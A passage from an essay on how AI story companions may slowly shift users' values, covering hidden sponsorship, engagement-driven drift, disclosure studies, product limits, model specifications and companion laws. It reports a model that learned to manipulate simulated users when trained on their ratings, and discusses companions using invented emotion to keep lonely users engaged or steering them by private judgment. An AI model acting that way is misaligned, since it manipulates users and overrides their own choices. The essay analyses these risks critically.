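A manufacturer of infant formula secretly pays for Marta to recommend bottle-feeding to the new mothers in her town. This is manipulation, even if everything Marta tells the user about formula is true. The user would want to know about the payment, and it buys influence only because she doesn't know about it.

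A good cause makes the judgement harder but doesn't reverse it. Harvard's School of Public Health helped to develop a campaign against drunk driving, and Brown and Singhal report that by early 1990 the idea of a "designated driver" had appeared in 70 American prime-time series. Most viewers presumably didn't know the idea came from a campaign. Few would have minded finding out, unlike in the formula case, but sponsors are generally confident that nobody would mind.

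Training for engagement might gradually fill the stories with jealous lovers without anyone intending it, as in the earlier example of the user who came to like such characters. Without an intention, there is no message to disclose and many people would hesitate to call it manipulation, but the user is no better off. The fault is closer to negligence, and it depends on what the developer knows. A company that has never checked for this drift is careless, while one that has measured it, found that it raises revenue and left it alone has in effect adopted it as a policy.

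### Does telling people help?

Disclosure is the easiest limit to impose and the most popular with legislators. It could mean telling users that an AI wrote the story, that the AI may be biased, or that a named sponsor wants to change their minds. Researchers have tested the first two far more than the third.

Labelling a message as written by an AI or a human seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a public policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most people believed the label they saw, but the argument changed views by about the same amount in all three groups.

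Warnings about bias have also worked poorly. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had people write short texts on social questions with an assistant that suggested slanted phrases. The writers' own attitudes moved towards the slant, even when the researchers told them about the bias before or after the task. This is the closest of these experiments to co-writing a story, because the user writes part of the text herself and may take the result for her own opinion. Similarly, in the study of warning labels on sycophantic chatbots, the labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

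Fiction may be a little different, since an AI label made stories less absorbing in the experiments that Appel and colleagues cite. But absorption seems to explain only a small part of how stories persuade.

None of this research tested a notice that reads "a formula manufacturer paid for this character's advice". Such a notice might work better, because if stories lower people's resistance by making it seem that no one is arguing, naming who is arguing should restore it. But Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot changed attitudes far more than their hidden persuasion did. The two differed in much besides openness, so the comparison is only a reason not to assume that people resist whatever persuasion they can recognize.

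A disclosure can be worth having even if it doesn't change how anyone reacts to the story. It lets people decline before they start, and it gives journalists and regulators something to check. But the evidence rules out treating a disclosure as protection for people who continue with the story.

### Limits on the system itself

A settings page could let users choose what their stories are about and what they should avoid. This would deal with the objection that somebody else picked the values, and would make most story serials more like the one about walking. But a user who asks for "family life" still has no say over whether the ambitious sister ends up alone. The controls would also have to cover what the plots reward, and it is odd to ask someone who wants to be surprised to decide that in advance.

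They could also hold her to what she wanted on the day she signed up. The October 2026 Model Spec has a sensible example of how to handle this, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new edition with the previous one. A user who once asked the AI to stop him ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate lava cake. Ordering it without asking ignores his earlier request, and refusing outright applies that request too strictly. The AI should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether he would like to wait. A companion could do the same when a user who had ruled out violent lovers starts writing one.

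**Not training on attitude change.** A developer could promise never to reward a model for changing users' opinions. This would rule out the most direct way to train a persuasive storyteller, and the company could still measure attitudes as long as it never used the measurements in training. The promise would not prevent unintended drift. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate simulated users when trained only on their ratings. A promise that covers attitudes but not engagement therefore leaves out the incentive most companion companies have. It would also need an exception for the man who wants to walk more, because his serial is supposed to change him.

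The evidence favours limiting how long people spend with an AI story companion over limiting what it remembers about them. In the month-long British trial, the AI's memory made little difference to how people felt about it. Removing memory would also spoil a continuing story, which is the point of the product. Even without memory of past sessions, a model can infer a lot about a lonely user in a single evening. Memory may matter more in a system that uses stored information to target a person's reasons for their views, but nobody has tested that over months.

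No one has randomly assigned companion users to a daily cap on use. The case for a cap rests mainly on a non-randomized comparison between a month of conversations and a single session. A cap also treats a teenager who is writing a three-volume comedy the same as one who has stopped going to school.

Serial dramas and their episodes end, but an AI companion can always offer another scene. Building in endings would give users a natural moment to stop and might weaken their bond with any one character. It could also make the story more persuasive, because an endless role-play may never show the consequences of a character's choices. Designers who add endings to reduce dependence should therefore examine more carefully which choices those endings reward.

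Enforced breaks also carry a risk. In Deng and colleagues' study, some participants had worse depressive symptoms after a week without their characters. The break may not have caused this, but a gradual reduction seems wiser than a sudden one.

**Separate rules for minors.** The case for separate rules rests more on reasoning than on data. The experiments on persuasion, values and attachment described so far mostly recruited adults, so they can't show that teenagers' values are easier to shift. But teenagers are less able to judge what they are consenting to, many of them use these services heavily, and their values have had less time to settle. Most societies already accept this reasoning for advertising and films. However, a rule strict enough to protect the few teenagers who would otherwise be harmed will also take away play that many others say they enjoy and handle well.

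### Character.AI's switch to Stories

Character.AI has gone furthest with this last limit. In October 2025, after families sued the company over suicides and other harm to teenagers, it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats, starting at two hours a day. It offered them *Stories* instead, in which the user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then steers the plot by choosing between options at set points.

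Critics objected more to how the company carried out the ban than to the ban itself. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, pointed out that the company had not explained how it would check ages while protecting privacy, or addressed what might happen to young users who suddenly lost characters they had grown attached to. Deng and colleagues' results make the second worry reasonable. A ban also does not protect a 16-year-old who gives a false age or moves to a less careful service.

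*Stories* probably reduces the risks of attachment, because the user no longer confides in a character who answers at any hour, and a menu of options leaves less room for a conversation about suicide. Its effect on values could be better or worse than that of open-ended role-play, where a teenager can rewrite whatever she dislikes. In *Stories* the system sets her choices and their consequences, which is much closer to what Sabido did. This makes it easier for the company to find and correct a harmful pattern, but also to deliver a deliberate message. Whether teenagers are better off therefore depends on whether the company checks the plots, which a ban on chat doesn't require.

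### OpenAI's Model Spec

Many companions run on a general-purpose model made by another company, so the rules that model developers set for themselves matter too. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

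The 2025 edition already had the strictest language on manipulation. OpenAI set "red lines" that apply wherever its models run, including a ban on using them for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". It also barred the model from steering users towards its own agenda and from any relationship that weakens a user's desire for human company. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should still encourage users' ties with the people around them and not become a substitute for those people.

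The new edition goes further on what an AI should do when it thinks it knows better than the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. This is a good rule for a storyteller because it would stop Marta from quietly steering a user towards a smaller family when the model had worked out that the user would be happier.

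Under the 2025 edition, the model should normally describe moral controversies without taking sides, but it should not impose an objective point of view when a user asks for role-play or help with fiction. That exception is right for fiction, since a villain who presents both sides of every question would not be convincing. The new edition keeps objectivity as a default. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer one from what people seem to want to hear.

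These rules cover the three cases unevenly. The serial about walking is plainly fine. A developer supplied the formula manufacturer's message, so it isn't the model's own agenda, and any objection has to come from the red line on manipulation or from OpenAI's separate usage policies. Unintended drift is the hardest case to fit under the rules. A model whose stories keep rewarding jealous lovers has no agenda, and each story gives the user roughly what she asked for, so no single conversation would look like a violation.

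OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Slow influence through fiction is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in such cases.

For users aged 13 to 17, the Spec adds further requirements, such as involving a trusted adult when safety is at stake.

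### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on Claude's character than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values they want Claude to have and explain why, because they think judgement handles unforeseen situations better than a checklist does. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

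The text Anthropic published in January 2026 defines manipulation much as Akbulut and colleagues do, as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's reason. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Its version of the explanation test is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is, not by making people feel compelled to come back.

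Under Claude's constitution, role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, because the honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. A character like Marta may therefore claim to have delivered 400 babies. But the constitution also bans manipulation, and a character's invented grief could still be manipulative if it is used to keep a lonely user online.

The friend standard applies to a whole relationship, so it suits slow changes better than a rule about single replies. But a model that has only one conversation and a few saved notes can't easily detect that a user's outlook has changed over a year. Askell and Carlsmith also limit the constitution to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

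### What the law covers

Laws on AI companions change quickly, so operators should check each statute for amendments since its adoption. None of the three Western laws below was originally written with gradual changes in values in mind.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

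Because of the words "or the effect", a company can break the law without intending the harm. Even so, the law would rarely cover a slow shift of values. Such a shift may come from thousands of plots that lean the same way, and it may be impossible to identify either a technique that caused it or a decision it changed. A woman who comes to care more about status over two years of stories will make many choices a little differently, and it would be very hard to show that the stories caused any one of them and that it did her significant harm. The hidden formula advertisement is more likely to be caught, since it involves deception and a particular decision, though a court would still have to find the harm.

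Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. This could protect a child or someone deep in debt. The article doesn't list loneliness, so lawyers would have to argue that it counts as a social situation.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Most AI story companions would fit that description, but the law exempts video-game characters that can talk only about the game. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the companion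 isn't human and that it's time to take a break. They must also take steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted the unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed that provision, which came closest to addressing unintended drift. Without it, a companion could change a user's values considerably and still comply with the law.

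New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The state attorney general enforces the law. It doesn't regulate what the stories contain, so it doesn't cover stories that shift users' values.

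The three-hour interval is long compared with normal use. Someone who spends 75 minutes a day with a companion, in one sitting, would never reach the reminder. Even if she did, the experiments on labels suggest that reminding her that Marta is an AI would not make Marta much less persuasive.

The draft rules that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 come closest to covering slow influence, though the binding text may differ. The draft applied to AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It prohibited emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions, and it barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or getting them addicted. Users would see a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and minors would need a guardian's consent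 for emotional companionship.

A ban on designing for psychological control or dependence applies to the product as a whole, so a regulator would not have to identify a specific harmful decision, which Article 5 requires. The ban could well cover a deliberate attempt to change users' values through fiction. Whether it covers accidental drift is less certain, because the wording concerns what a provider intends.

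The draft also required training data to conform to "core socialist values" and reflect traditional Chinese culture. The regulator would presumably welcome stories that moved users towards those values, but not stories that moved them away. Brown and Singhal had asked who decides what is prosocial. Under the draft the regulator decides, which is the answer they trusted least.
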